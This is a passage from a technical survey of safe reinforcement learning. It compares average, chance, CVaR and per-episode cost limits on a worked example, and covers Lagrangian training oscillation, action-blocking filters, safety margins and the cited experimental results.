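The Rockafellar-Uryasev formula gets around this. If we fix η = 20, the limit requires the average excess over 20 to be at most 0.1 × (25 − 20) = 0.5. This is an ordinary limit on the average of a modified cost, which is 0 for careful and brisk work, 80 for reckless work and 380 for extreme work. With a penalty of 0.325 per unit of excess, brisk and reckless work both score 14 and the other two score less, so the best mixture is among the highest-scoring policies.

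The difficulty is now to find the right η:

| η | Allowed average excess | Best policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.5 | Careful, reckless in 2.5% | 10.75 |
| 10 | 1.5 | Careful, brisk in 15% | 10.6 |
| 19 | 0.6 | Careful, brisk in 60% | 12.4 |
| 20 | 0.5 | Brisk, reckless in 0.625% | 14.16 |
| 25 | 0 | Brisk | 14 |

The reward falls before it rises, so a search that starts near η = 0 and only moves uphill stops at 10.75. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2024), in *Spectral-Risk Safe Reinforcement Learning with Convergence Guarantees*, instead keep a probability for each candidate threshold, train a policy for every candidate, and shift probability towards the thresholds whose policies give the highest reward within the limit. They prove that this converges to the best policy when the numbers of states, actions and candidate thresholds are finite. They say earlier methods guaranteed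 only a local optimum, such as the one at η = 0 in the table.

Lee, Pougkakiotis and colleagues (2025), in *Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Optimized Certainty Equivalents*, also fix the threshold first. Optimized certainty equivalents are a family of risk measures that replace the excess in the formula with other functions, and CVaR is one member. With the threshold fixed, an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can train the policy. Lee and colleagues prove that replacing the limits with multipliers then leaves the best achievable value unchanged, provided that for every threshold in a range around the best one, some policy stays strictly within the limits.

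Their limit, however, applies to single steps rather than whole episodes. Suppose episodes last 1,000 steps and each unsafe step has a cost of 1. One agent takes 25 unsafe steps in every episode, and another takes 250 in one episode out of ten and none in the rest. For both agents, 2.5% of all steps are unsafe, so the worst tenth of steps has an average cost of 0.25. But the worst tenth of episodes has an average cost of 25 for the first agent and 250 for the second. A limit on the worst steps can restrict severe harm in single steps, but it doesn't stop an agent from concentrating many small violations in a few episodes.

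### Why the agent needs to know its past cost

Dynamic programming, the standard way to solve a Markov decision process, works backwards from the last step and finds the best action in each state. Xia, Yu and Glynn (2023), in *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes*, note that dynamic programming fails for CVaR. An extra unit of cost raises the CVaR only if the episode's total ends up above η, so the agent needs to know its cost so far, as it does under a chance constraint. Xia and colleagues credit Bäuerle and Ott (2011) with the standard remedy of adding the accumulated cost to the state. The enlarged problem is an ordinary Markov decision process, but its state space is continuous and hard to compute with.

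In *Risk-Aware Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Non-Stationary Policies*, Yang, Jin and colleagues (2024) measured how much this information helps in a ten-step task. Without a limit, the best policy has a reward of 25 and a cost of 25. They set the budget at 15 and compared agents that observe only the current state with agents that also observe how high their cost so far ranks among the costs they might have had.

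| Average cost at most 15 over | Reward, current state only | Reward, with past cost |
|---|---|---|
| All episodes | 15.00 | 15.00 |
| The worst half | 12.07 | 14.40 |
| The worst tenth | 9.40 | 13.93 |

Knowing its past cost does not help an agent earn more reward under a limit on average cost, but it raises the reward by 48% under a limit on the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes. This is because an agent that has incurred little cost so far can take risks that an agent that has incurred a lot should avoid.

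Under a chance constraint, the same memory made the agent more reckless after a violation. A CVaR limit removes that incentive in the two-job version of the example, where one careful and one brisk job cost 20 in total. After a reckless first job, a second reckless job would earn 30 more but add 100 units of excess. That is a gain of 0.3 per unit, below the price of 0.325, so the agent does the second job carefully.

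### Training methods and their results

Chow and colleagues laid the theoretical foundation in the 2010s with algorithms that adjust the policy, the threshold and the multiplier together. A 2021 method, Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, simplified the problem by assuming total cost follows a normal distribution, whose worst tenth averages 1.755 standard deviations above the mean. This assumption can be badly wrong. If the agent does brisk work in 90% of episodes and extreme work in 10%, the normal formula gives a CVaR of about 258 when the true value is 400.

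Later methods learn the distribution instead. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* trains a neural network that takes a state, an action and a fraction, such as 0.9, and estimates the level that the remaining cost will stay below with that probability. For the fraction 0.9, training penalizes an estimate that is too low nine times as heavily as one that is too high, which pushes the estimate to the level that 90% of outcomes stay below. The software averages 32 such estimates from the upper part of the distribution. The agent's training score is its estimated reward minus λ times this average, plus a bonus for varied behaviour.

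The multiplier λ responds to the CVaR of recent real episodes, not the network's estimate. If it used the estimate and the network underestimated the tail early in training, the penalty would stay too low. Kim and colleagues describe a related error in another version of Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic, which estimates the tail cost for each state and then averages over states. Suppose half of all episodes are easy and cost 0, and half are crowded and cost 50. The average of the two tail costs is 25, but the worst tenth of all episodes costs 50. In their tests on simulated navigation tasks, this method earned the highest reward and broke the limit.

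*Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* reports tests on ten simulated robot tasks with a cost budget of 25. The method had the lowest average cost in seven of them, including one tie. In four of the ten tasks, it also had the highest reward among the methods whose average cost stayed within the budget. In the other six, at least one other method within the budget earned a higher reward. On the navigation task PointGoal1, for example, its reward was 11.0, against 16.4 for the best competitor within the budget.

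These results give little information about the worst episodes. The method limits the average of the worst half rather than the worst tenth, and Tetteh and Fleming point out that the published tables give only mean costs. A mean cost of m guarantees only that the worst tenth averages at most 10m. Three of the ten tasks had a mean of 2.5 or less, so the worst tenth of their test episodes averaged at most 25. On a hopping robot the mean was 12.5, so the worst tenth could have averaged as much as 125.

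Kim and colleagues tested their method with a limit on the average of the worst quarter of episodes. Four of the tasks were navigation tasks from the same family of benchmarks. The other two used simulated walking robots, each with separate limits on balance, body height and step timing. In all six tasks, their method earned the highest reward of the methods that stayed within the limits. The proof of convergence doesn't cover these tasks because their states and actions are continuous.

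*Safety-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Post-Training Reachability Verification for Robot Navigation* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2026) limits the average cost of the worst tenth of outcomes for a robot that drives to a goal among eight obstacles. Each step within half a metre of an obstacle adds 1 to the cost, and the agent observes its remaining budget. The table gives simulation results for five of the methods the paper compares.

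| Method | Limit | Reached the goal | Collided |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | CVaR | 98.3% | 1.7% |
| RCPO | Average cost | 90.0% | 4.0% |
| Worst-Case Soft Actor Critic | CVaR | 88.0% | 12.0% |
| CVaR-CPO | CVaR | 76.0% | 24.0% |
| TD3 | None | 76.7% | 15.0% |

Two of the three CVaR methods collided more often than the method with an average limit, and one collided more often than the agent with no limit, so the choice of limit didn't determine safety on its own. RCPO had a lower average cost than the best method, 1.17 against 1.52, but collided more than twice as often. The best method's collision rate rose from 1.7% to 8% when it was tested on a physical robot over 500 trials.

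The way that method updates λ also makes it hard to attribute the result to the limit. The software compares the budget with the estimated Value at Risk plus the mean cost. This sum is easier to measure than the CVaR but can be far from it. With brisk work in 90% of episodes and extreme work in 10%, the Value at Risk is 20 and the mean cost is 58, so the sum is 78, while the CVaR is 400.

### Few episodes in the tail

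With α = 0.1, the CVaR of a batch of 100 episodes is the average of only the ten worst, so a single severe episode can change it. If the agent follows the best policy in the example, a batch contains no reckless episodes about 53% of the time, and the measured CVaR is then 20. With one reckless episode, it is 28. No batch gives the true value of 25, so a multiplier updated from these measurements drifts down and then jumps up even when the policy is exactly right.

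A learned cost distribution helps because the network trains on every step of every episode, but its errors still matter more in a narrow tail. *Safe Langevin Soft Actor Critic* proves that if the network's estimates across the whole distribution have a typical (root-mean-square) error of δ, the error in the CVaR is at most δ/√α. If δ is 2 units of cost, this bound is 2.8 when α = 0.5, 6.3 when α = 0.1 and 20 when α = 0.01. Subtracting the bound from the budget would compensate for the error, but nobody knows δ exactly in practice, and the reported experiments use the full budget of 25.

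### Choosing α

The same budget of 25 leads to different behaviour at each level of α:

| Share of episodes in the average | Best policy | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|
| All | Careful, reckless in 1 out of 4 | 17.5 |
| Worst half | Brisk, reckless in 1 out of 32 | 14.81 |
| Worst tenth | Brisk, reckless in 1 out of 160 | 14.16 |
| Worst hundredth | Brisk, reckless in 1 out of 1,600 | 14.02 |

In this example, limiting the average of the worst half of outcomes leaves the worst tenth with an average of 45. The agent's behaviour can also change abruptly. When α rises past about 0.68, the best policy switches from brisk work with 4% reckless episodes to careful work with 17% reckless episodes.

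A designer can limit CVaR at several levels at once. Krokhmal, Palmquist and Uryasev (2002), in *Portfolio optimization with conditional value-at-risk objective and constraints*, do this to shape the whole distribution of losses, and they tried the approach on a portfolio of S&P 100 shares. In the example, the worst hundredth of episodes averages 70 under the best policy for α = 0.1. Adding a limit of 40 on that average would cut reckless work from one episode in 160 to one in 400.

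The meaning of α can also differ between programs. Kim and colleagues write α = 0.75 for the worst quarter of episodes, and He and colleagues write α = 0.9 for the worst tenth. Copying 0.9 into a program that uses α for the worst fraction itself would limit the average of the worst 90% of episodes, which is close to limiting the plain average.

### Over-caution

An agent that learns under a tail penalty may avoid anything unfamiliar and never discover actions that are both safe and rewarding. Kim and colleagues found that stricter tail limits lowered the reward on their navigation task. A study by He and colleagues found the opposite, with the success rate rising from 86% to 90% and then 98.3% as the limit narrowed from the worst 90% of episodes to the worst half and then the worst tenth. The difference is probably in the tasks. In the second one, a collision ends the episode, so the agent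 has to avoid collisions to reach the goal.

One remedy is to use separate policies for exploration and deployment. ORAC, a 2025 method by McCarthy and colleagues that Tetteh and Fleming adapted, trains several networks to estimate reward and cost. Where the networks disagree, the exploration policy uses a higher reward and a lower cost than their average estimates, which leads it to explore there. The deployed policy keeps the full tail penalty. Remedies of this kind are not certain to work, and Tetteh and Fleming found navigation tasks on which tail-aware training failed.

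### The single worst episode

A CVaR limit does not cap the cost of a single episode. If the agent chooses brisk work in the other episodes, the example's limit allows an option with cost x in a fraction 0.5/(x − 20) of episodes. A cost of 5,020 is allowed in one episode out of 10,000, and the agent would choose that option if its reward were above 1,639. This may be acceptable for a cost such as lost revenue, but it usually isn't for a death.

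Spectral risk measures sort episodes by cost and average them with weights that never decrease towards the worst end. CVaR gives no weight to the best 90% of episodes and equal weight to the rest, while other spectral measures keep raising the weight up to the worst episode. Kim and colleagues trained policies under three spectral measures, matched them for average cost, and recorded 500 episodes of each. The policy trained under CVaR had the widest gap between its median and 99th-percentile episode costs.

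Yang and colleagues similarly describe the whole range of limits by how each one weights episodes. Equal weight on every episode gives the average limit, and equal weight on the worst share of episodes gives CVaR. Putting all the weight on the single worst outcome gives a per-episode limit, which rules out the 5,020.

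## Limiting every episode, adding a margin and comparing the options

A per-episode limit of 25 rules out any way of working that can cost more than 25, even if the agent would rarely choose it. In the example, only careful and brisk work remain, so the agent always works briskly. Each episode earns 14 and costs 20, leaving 5 units of the limit unused because no option costs exactly 25.

Under the other forms of limit, the agent used up its allowance by mixing in a small share of work that draws more complaints. Mixing doesn't help when the limit applies to every episode, because even one reckless episode in a million breaks it. The agent's behaviour therefore changes only in jumps as the limit moves, as it does when the agent must pick one way of working and keep to it. A counting system that misses one complaint per episode changes nothing at a limit of 25, but makes reckless work look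 permissible at a limit of 99.

Papers call a limit on every episode an "almost sure" constraint, because it must hold with probability one. Random variation in cost matters much more under this form than under the others. Suppose the cost of brisk work is normally distributed with a mean of 20 and a standard deviation of 2. It exceeds the limit of 25 in about 0.6% of episodes, which is enough to rule out brisk work, and the reward falls to 10.

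### Putting the remaining budget in the state

In the two-job version of the example, suppose the total cost may never exceed 25 and brisk work on a job costs either 0 or 20 with equal probability. An agent that observes its cost so far does the first job briskly. If that job cost nothing, it does the second briskly too, and otherwise carefully. Its expected reward is 14 + 0.5 × 14 + 0.5 × 10 = 26. An agent that can't observe its cost can safely do only one job briskly and earns 24.

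Sootla, Cowen-Rivers and colleagues (2022), in *Sauté RL*, build a training method on this idea. They leave the learning algorithm alone and change the task:

1. The agent observes its remaining budget, which starts at d, along with the rest of the state.
2. After each step, the software subtracts that step's cost from the remaining budget.
3. If the remaining budget falls below zero, the agent receives a penalty of n instead of its reward at every step until the episode ends.

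An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the changed task. With an infinite penalty, if some policy has a finite expected score, the best policy is guaranteed to keep every episode within the budget with probability one and to earn the most reward of all policies that do so. Software needs a finite penalty n, so a small risk of breaking the budget can be worth taking. If a shortcut adds 1 to the reward and has a one in 1,000 chance of breaking the budget, the agent gains from it whenever the total penalty is below about 1,000. The penalty also accumulates step by step, so breaking the budget near the end of an episode brings a smaller total penalty than breaking it early.

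Raising n indefinitely doesn't solve this. On a task of balancing a double pendulum, Sootla and colleagues found that raising n from 0 to 100 reduced the number of episodes over budget, but values of 10,000 and 100,000 increased it again. They attribute the increase to numerical problems, because the ordinary score for a step lies between 0 and 1.

They also trained agents to swing up a pendulum with a budget of 30 and tested five training runs on 100 episodes each. The modified versions of three standard algorithms stayed within the budget in every test episode. With no violations in 500 episodes, the true violation rate could still be as high as 0.6% at 95% confidence. Methods that limit the average cost sometimes exceeded the budget. On a harder navigation task, the modified method went over budget in a few episodes, while the methods that limit the average cost performed the task better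 on average but regularly exceeded the budget.

On the double pendulum, an agent that could not see its remaining budget left much of it unused and did the task much worse, like the agent that earns 24 instead of 26. Showing agents their budget also let those trained with random budgets between 5 and 100 work under budgets of 40 and 80 without retraining. However, the method offers no protection during training, and each additional limit adds another number to the state, which can slow learning.

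### Blocking unsafe actions

Wachi and colleagues prove that, because costs are never negative, limiting the total cost of an episode is the same as requiring each step to cost no more than the remaining budget. A separate program can therefore check each action before the agent takes it and replace any that would cost too much. Examples include shields, which check actions against formal rules, and safety layers, which adjust an action to the nearest one that satisfies the limit.

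The easiest check gives each step a fixed share of the budget. In the two-job task, the share would be 12.5 per job, which rules out brisk work and reduces the reward to 20. *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chow, Nachum and colleagues, 2018) notes that such step-by-step limits keep the agent safe even during training but are conservative. The paper's method uses a baseline policy that already meets the limit to calculate an allowance for each state. The agent may choose only actions whose cost, plus the average allowance of the possible next states, is within the current state's allowance. Over an episode, this keeps the expected total cost within the starting state's allowance, which is at most d. The method still limits an average, so single episodes can exceed d.

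Checking only the next step isn't enough when an action can commit the agent to a later violation. A car travelling at 20 metres per second with brakes that slow it by 8 metres per second squared needs 25 metres to stop. At that speed and 24 metres from a wall, it hasn't hit anything but can no longer avoid a collision. The check must keep the car out of every state from which it can't stop in time.

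A predictive filter does this by simulating several steps ahead. *A predictive modular approach to constraint satisfaction under uncertainty* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes one that works with any controller. At each moment, the filter checks whether the controller's proposed action can begin a sequence of actions that meets every limit over the simulated period. If it can, the filter lets the action through. Otherwise, it substitutes the closest action that can.

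The filter's guarantee depends on the accuracy of its model. An agent trying to arrive quickly will drive until the filter intervenes, 25 metres from the wall. If the brakes actually slow the car by 7.5 metres per second squared, it hits the wall at 5 metres per second. Wachi and colleagues list several blocking methods with proofs of safety both during and after training, and *Sauté RL* as safe only after training has converged. According to Sootla and colleagues, work that borrows from classical control often assumes partial knowledge of how the environment behaves and a safe policy to start from.

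### Learning which states are still safe

When no model is available, the agent can learn from experience which states are still safe. In *Breaking Safety Paradox with Feasible Dual Policy Iteration*, Yang, Teh and colleagues (2026) define a policy's feasible region as the set of states from which the policy never breaks its limit. They estimate this region by training a neural network to predict the average of γ^N, where N is the number of steps until the first violation and γ is slightly below 1. With γ = 0.99, the average for a state is about 0.90 if the first violation always comes after 10 steps, about 0.37 if it always comes after 100 steps, and 0 if it never comes.

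As the policy gets safer, it provides less data about violations. The researchers prove that the upper bound on the network's relative error grows as this happens, which they call the safety paradox. (A larger bound allows for larger errors but doesn't prove that they occur.) To collect more data about violations, they train a second policy that tries to break the limit while staying close to the first. Once more than 95% of the visited states look safe, the second policy collects half of the data, and the software reweights that data to correct for the difference between the two policies. They report the fewest violations of any method they compared on a standard set of simulated robot tasks, with rewards that matched or came close to the best. Because the second policy tries to break the limit, this kind of training belongs in a simulator.

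The network's scores are almost never exactly zero, so the software accepts any action that scores 0.1 or less. An action with a 9% chance of an immediate violation would pass, as would one that is certain to lead to a violation 230 steps later if γ = 0.99. A learned estimate can therefore make violations rare but can't rule them out.

### When no safe action is left

Bad luck, a fault or a poor earlier decision can leave an agent with no action that satisfies its limit. The infinite penalty in *Sauté RL* then can't guide the agent's choice, because every option scores equally badly. With a finite penalty, as under a chance constraint, the agent's penalty is the same however far it exceeds the limit. Whoever sets the limit needs to decide separately what the agent should do after a breach, such as stopping or handing control to a person.

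The filter of Wang and colleagues may temporarily exceed some limits, with a penalty that depends on the size of the excess. When it can't satisfy all of these limits, it searches for the violation with the smallest penalty. It has no such allowance for limits that are physically impossible to exceed.

Limits can also conflict. Skogestad (2026), in *Advanced PID architectures for tracking changing active constraints*, gives the example of a cow barn with one fan. Carbon dioxide should stay below 1,000 parts per million and the temperature between 5 and 20 °C. On a cold day with many cows, the fan has to run faster to clean the air but slower to keep the barn warm. Skogestad gives clean air priority, so the temperature may fall below 5 °C.

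A more elaborate version adds a heater and changes the priorities as conditions get worse. The heater comes on at 4 °C. If it is already at full power and the temperature reaches 0 °C, the controller gives up the carbon dioxide limit of 1,000 parts per million and slows the fan. If carbon dioxide then reaches 3,000, which would make the cows sick, the fan speeds up again even though the barn will freeze. An agent with several limits needs a similar order of priority, and it's better to set that order in advance than to let it depend on the relative sizes of the penalties.

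### Controlling the tail through the average

Standard training software usually limits only the average cost, but a strict enough limit on the average also controls the worst episodes. Suppose the worst tenth of episodes have an average cost of CVaR. Even if all the others cost nothing, the overall average is 0.1 × CVaR. In general, when costs are never negative,

average cost ≥ α × CVaR, so CVaR ≤ average cost / α.

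Keeping the average at or below α × d therefore guarantees that CVaR is at most d. The same rule follows from setting the threshold η to zero in the Rockafellar-Uryasev formula. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) uses the inequality for any threshold. In *Interpreting Primal-Dual Algorithms for Constrained Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Tabas, Zamzam and Zhang (2023) use the same inequality to turn an ordinary penalty into a CVaR limit for groups of agents.

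With α = 0.1 and d = 25, the average cost can be at most 2.5. In the example, this gives a reward of 10.75, against 14.16 under a direct CVaR limit. The average limit gives 3.41 less because it counts the 20 units of cost that brisk work adds in every episode, even though a cost of 20 keeps the worst tenth of episodes within the limit of 25.

How much reward the rule loses depends on ordinary episodes. If brisk work didn't exist, both limits would lead to the same policy and the rule would lose nothing. The rule therefore works better for harms that most episodes avoid entirely, such as collisions, than for quantities that add up in every episode, such as energy use. Tabas and colleagues reduce the loss by choosing a threshold above zero, such as 20, which gave the best result in the example.

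### Why a solution on the boundary often breaks the limit

Any of these limits can fail if the numbers behind it are slightly wrong. Suppose training stops at a policy whose measured average cost is exactly at the limit of 25. If the measurement is as likely to be too low as too high, the true average is above 25 about half the time. A policy far inside the limit would still satisfy it despite the same error, but maximizing reward usually brings the agent up to the boundary.

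The best-known evidence comes from linear programs. *Robust Optimization* (Ben-Tal, El Ghaoui and Nemirovski, 2009) examines PILOT4, a problem with 1,000 variables and 410 constraints from the public NETLIB collection. A commercial solver's solution meets one constraint with equality. Many of that constraint's coefficients, such as 15.79081, look like measurements, which are unlikely to be accurate to more than three or four digits. Random changes of up to 0.1% in these coefficients made the solution break the constraint in half of 1,000 trials. The average violation, counting trials without one as zero, was 125% of the required value.

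A 0.1% error can do this much damage because the constraint subtracts terms totaling about 104,935 from a term of about 104,958, and the difference must be at least 23.4. A 0.1% error in either amount is about 105, or 450% of the required difference.

Ben-Tal and Nemirovski (2000), in *Robust solutions of Linear Programming problems contaminated with uncertain data*, had studied 90 problems from the same collection. In 13 of them, errors of only 0.01% could break some constraint by more than 50%. They then looked for the best solutions that would satisfy the constraints for every error within a given range. Protecting against errors of up to 0.1% worsened the objective by less than 1% in every problem. These results come from one collection of planning problems, so the loss could be larger in others.

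Choosing among many candidates makes this problem worse. Suppose ten policies each work recklessly in 27% of episodes and so exceed the average limit of 25 by 2. In a test of 100 episodes, each has about a 37% chance of appearing to meet the limit. The chance that at least one of the ten does is about 99%, and the optimizer will choose from those that do. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) describes the corresponding problem for objectives, known as the optimizer's curse. The best value found on a sample is, on average, better than the true best value, and the chosen solution usually performs worse in reality than on the sample.

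Testing the chosen solution on fresh data removes this selection effect. *Optimization for One, Feasibility for Most* (Dumouchelle, Yao and colleagues, 2026) applies this to chance constraints, which planners often handle by requiring a solution to work in, say, 90% of sampled scenarios. Solutions found this way often worked in fewer than 90% of other scenarios. The paper's method instead generates many candidates with little computation, concentrating on those near the boundary, and then checks them on a large separate sample.

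A certified version of the method requires a success rate on the separate sample slightly above the limit. On knapsack, matching and route-planning problems, it met the limit every time, and its average objective was at most 0.64% worse than the best any method found. Formulas that guarantee feasibility without a separate check were several percent worse.

### Backing off from the limit

Chemical engineers have long dealt with this problem because a plant's most profitable operating point usually lies on several limits at once, such as a maximum temperature and a minimum purity. The abstract of *A mixed-integer formulation for back-off under constrained predictive control* explains that the operating point must move inside these limits so that disturbances don't push the plant over them. The distance it moves, called the back-off, depends on the plant's behaviour, its control system, and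 the type and size of the disturbances. Krishnamoorthy and Skogestad (2020) describe the simplest approach as controlling the active constraints at their limits, possibly with a back-off.

How much to back off depends on whether the limit applies to an average or to every moment. If only the average has to meet it, as with the purity of a product that collects in a tank, the back-off needs to cover measurement errors. If the limit applies at every moment, as with a temperature at which a tank would explode, the back-off must also cover the largest swing that the control system allows. Similarly, a margin that suits an average limit on an agent may be far too small for a per-episode one.

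Every back-off also reduces profit, so Skogestad recommends controlling the bottleneck of a process tightly to keep the back-off small. Wang and colleagues measured the trade-off in a simulation of antibody production. At least 35% of the antibodies had to have a certain sugar pattern, or the producer had to reject the product. Profit was highest at 35%.

| Control method | Breaches of the 35% limit | Average economic loss |
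|---|---|---|
| Ordinary controller | Frequent | 1.43 |
| With predictive filter, no margin | Frequent but smaller | 1.06 |
| With predictive filter, margin of 0.1 | None | 1.28 |

The margin was about 6% of the limit on glucose uptake, the quantity that the filter controlled. It ended the violations but was larger than the most economical margin. The researchers therefore adjusted the margin during operation by trying slightly different values and moving towards the one with the lower total loss. This makes sense when a breach has a known price, but not for harms that nobody should trade against profit.

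*Artificial-reference tracking MPC with probabilistically validated performance on industrial embedded systems* (2025) describes a controller that works with tightened limits and a separate validation procedure that gives a probabilistic bound on how well the real plant meets the original limits. Structural engineers often use much larger margins. According to Ben-Tal and colleagues, designers of a railway bridge typically increase dimensions that affect safety by 30% to 50% to allow for inaccurate models and rare events.

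### Working out a margin

Under the best policy for an average limit of 25, the cost of an episode has a standard deviation of 43.3, so an average over 100 episodes has a standard error of about 4.3. For one-sided 95% confidence, the margin is 1.645 standard errors, or about 7.1, so the measured average should be at most about 18. A policy whose true average is 25 would pass this test only about 4% of the time.

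One way to apply the margin is to train with a budget of 18 instead of 25. The best policy then works recklessly in 18% of episodes, and its reward falls from 17.5 to 15.4. This drop of 2.1 is the multiplier, 0.3, times the 7 units of margin. With 10,000 episodes, the margin shrinks to about 0.7 and lowers the reward by about 0.2. The standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of episodes, so halving the margin takes four times as many episodes.

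The size of the margin also depends on how the agent distributes its cost across episodes. An agent that does extreme work in one episode out of 16 and careful work in the rest also averages 25, but its standard error over 100 episodes is 9.7, so the target would have to be about 9. The calculation fails when harms are very rare. If one episode in 100 costs 2,500 and the others cost nothing, the true average is again 25, but about 37% of tests with 100 episodes contain no costly episode, so their measured average and standard error are both zero.

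The 95% also applies to a single policy chosen before the test. If the designer tests ten policies on 100 episodes each and picks one that passes, the risk of error for each policy must be 0.5% to keep the overall risk at 5%, which lowers the target to about 14. The target can stay at 18 if the designer tests the chosen policy on 100 new episodes.

A margin doesn't change how the agent uses the rest of its limit. With a budget of 18, there are fewer reckless episodes, but each still has a cost of 100. Under the per-episode limit, the 5 units of slack already act as a margin, since the designer could lower the limit to 20 without changing the agent's behaviour. Lowering it to 19 would rule out brisk work and reduce the reward to 10.

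### The options side by side

The table shows the best policy in the example under each form of limit.

| Limit | Behaviour | Reward | Average cost | Episodes above 25 | Average of worst tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Extreme | 60 | 400 | 100% | 400 |
| Average at most 25 | Careful 75%, reckless 25% | 17.5 | 25 | 25% | 100 |
| Average at most 18 (with margin) | Careful 82%, reckless 18% | 15.4 | 18 | 18% | 100 |
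| At most 10% of episodes above 25 | Brisk 90%, extreme 10% | 18.6 | 58 | 10% | 400 |
| Both average at most 25 and at most 10% above 25 | Careful 15%, brisk 75%, reckless 10% | 16 | 25 | 10% | 100 |
| Worst tenth at most 25 on average | Brisk 99.4%, reckless 0.6% | 14.16 | 20.5 | 0.6% | 25 |
| Average at most 2.5 | Careful 97.5%, reckless 2.5% | 10.75 | 2.5 | 2.5% | 25 |
| No episode above 25 | Brisk | 14 | 20 | 0% | 20 |

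The agent earns only 0.16 less reward under the per-episode limit than under the limit on the worst tenth, because brisk work gives nearly the maximum possible under either. Without brisk work, the per-episode limit would allow only careful work, and the gap would be 0.75. Wachi and colleagues note that agents usually earn less under stricter forms of constraint, and that the choice of form should depend on how much safety the task requires.

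An average limit suits costs that offset each other over many episodes, such as fuel. A limit on the probability of a violation suits failures that are all about equally bad. Ben-Tal and colleagues give the examples of lost emails and long waits at a call centre, where a small failure rate is meaningful because the service handles so many customers. They doubt that such a guarantee means much to someone with a pension, because each person relies on a pension fund only once. If the size of a failure also matters, the probability limit needs a cap on severity. In the example, adding a ban on any episode with a cost above 100 to the 10% limit would replace extreme work with reckless work, reducing the average cost from 58 to 28 and the reward from 18.6 to 16.6.

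A limit on the worst share of episodes is better for losses that vary widely in size but are recoverable, such as repair bills or trading losses. Irreversible harm to a particular person calls for a limit on every episode, ideally with a separate program that blocks actions that would break it. This requires a reliable cost measurement at every step, a margin for model errors, and a plan for situations in which every available action breaks the limit.

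## Training with a Lagrange multiplier and where the agent ends up

The best policy under an average limit of 25 is careful in three quarters of episodes and reckless in the rest. A training program has to find such a policy by trial and error. The most common method adjusts a Lagrange multiplier during training, and it often oscillates around the best policy without settling on it.

### The training loop

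The program starts with some policy and a multiplier λ, often zero, and repeats four steps:

1. Run a batch of episodes with the current policy and record the reward and cost of each.
2. Average the episode costs to estimate J_C.
3. Improve the policy with an ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm, using reward minus λ times cost in place of the reward.
4. Change λ to λ + step size × (average cost − d), or to zero if the result is negative.

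*Deep Reinforcement Learning* notes that the method needs only small changes to existing software. Many researchers build it on proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used algorithm that keeps each change to the policy small, and call the result PPO-Lagrangian.

Step 2 uses only the batch's average cost, so how unevenly the cost is spread across the batch doesn't affect the update to λ. The spread doesn't affect step 3 either, because the average of reward minus λ times cost depends only on the average reward and the average cost. A designer who cares about the worst episodes has to change the cost used in the loop.

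The costs in step 2 should also come from real episodes. Shmueli and Shperberg (2026), in *Constrained Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning in Imagination*, train teams of agents mostly inside a learned simulator, which greatly reduces the amount of real interaction needed. The simulator underestimated the cost in 17 of 18 runs, by about a third on two tasks for which they give figures. If λ were set from the simulated costs, it would settle while the real cost was still too high, so they set it from the real episodes.

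### Swinging between careful and reckless

At a limit of 25, the multiplier λ in the example is 0.3. Careful and reckless work then both score 10 (for reckless work, 40 − 0.3 × 100 = 10), while brisk work scores 8 and extreme work −60. Reckless work scores highest at λ = 0.29, with 11, but its score falls to 9 at λ = 0.31, where careful work scores highest. At exactly 0.3, every mixture of careful and reckless work ties, including the best policy, but so do the policies of always working carefully and always working recklessly.

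Suppose the program finds the best policy for the current λ before it changes λ. The multiplier starts at zero and has a step size of 0.0004, and the program chooses careful work when there is a tie.

| Round | λ | Best policy at that λ | Average cost | Change in λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | Extreme | 400 | +0.15 |
| 2 to 6 | 0.15 to 0.27 | Reckless | 100 | +0.03 each |
| 7 | 0.30 | Careful | 0 | −0.01 |
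| 8 | 0.29 | Reckless | 100 | +0.03 |
| 9 to 11 | 0.32 to 0.30 | Careful | 0 | −0.01 each |
| 12 | 0.29 | Reckless | 100 | +0.03 |

From round 8 on, the same four rounds repeat. Their average cost is 25 and their average reward is 17.5, the same as the best policy's, but none of the policies in the cycle has a cost of 25. A smaller step size keeps λ closer to 0.3, but the policy still swings just as widely.

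Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, argue that this is common. For any fixed λ, some deterministic policy is among the best, but the best policy under a limit is often random. When it is, policies must tie at the right λ, and the program can't determine from λ alone which of them to choose.

In their example, an agent patrols three places. It must spend at least a third of its time at each of two posts and as much of the rest as possible at the base, where it can't stay for two steps in a row. Each step at the base earns a reward of 1, and each step at a post earns that post's multiplier. If both multipliers are below 1, the agent returns to the base as often as it can. If one post's multiplier is above 1 and above the other's, the agent stays at that post all the time. If both equal 1, every policy scores the same, even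 one that never visits the second post.

Real training programs make one small improvement to the policy and then update λ, rather than finding the best policy for each λ. The usual theoretical version, which is the starting point for *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024), multiplies the probability of each option by e^(rate × score) and rescales the results to sum to 1. An agent that chooses between careful and reckless work in this way still doesn't settle. If it begins with half its episodes reckless and λ at 0.3, and makes very small updates, its share of reckless episodes swings between 50% and 8% indefinitely, averaging 25% over each full cycle.

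Cost swings because λ lags behind it. λ keeps rising as long as cost is above 25, so it peaks only when cost has fallen back to 25. By then λ is too high, and cost keeps falling. Cost therefore peaks a quarter of a cycle before λ. In *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods*, Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel (2020) saw the same quarter-cycle lag when they trained simulated robots, and found swings or overshooting in most of the tasks they tried.

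With a neural network, the delay can be long. In one training session on the patrol task, after about 382,000 practice runs, λ passed the value at which the agent should have changed posts, but the agent didn't change until about 390,000. λ kept rising during the delay, which made the next swing larger.

### The average over training and the final policy

A limit on the average over training is easy to guarantee. In step 4, λ rises by at least the step size times the excess cost, because replacing a negative λ with zero can only raise it. Adding up K rounds gives

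average excess over d ≤ (final λ − starting λ) / (step size × K).

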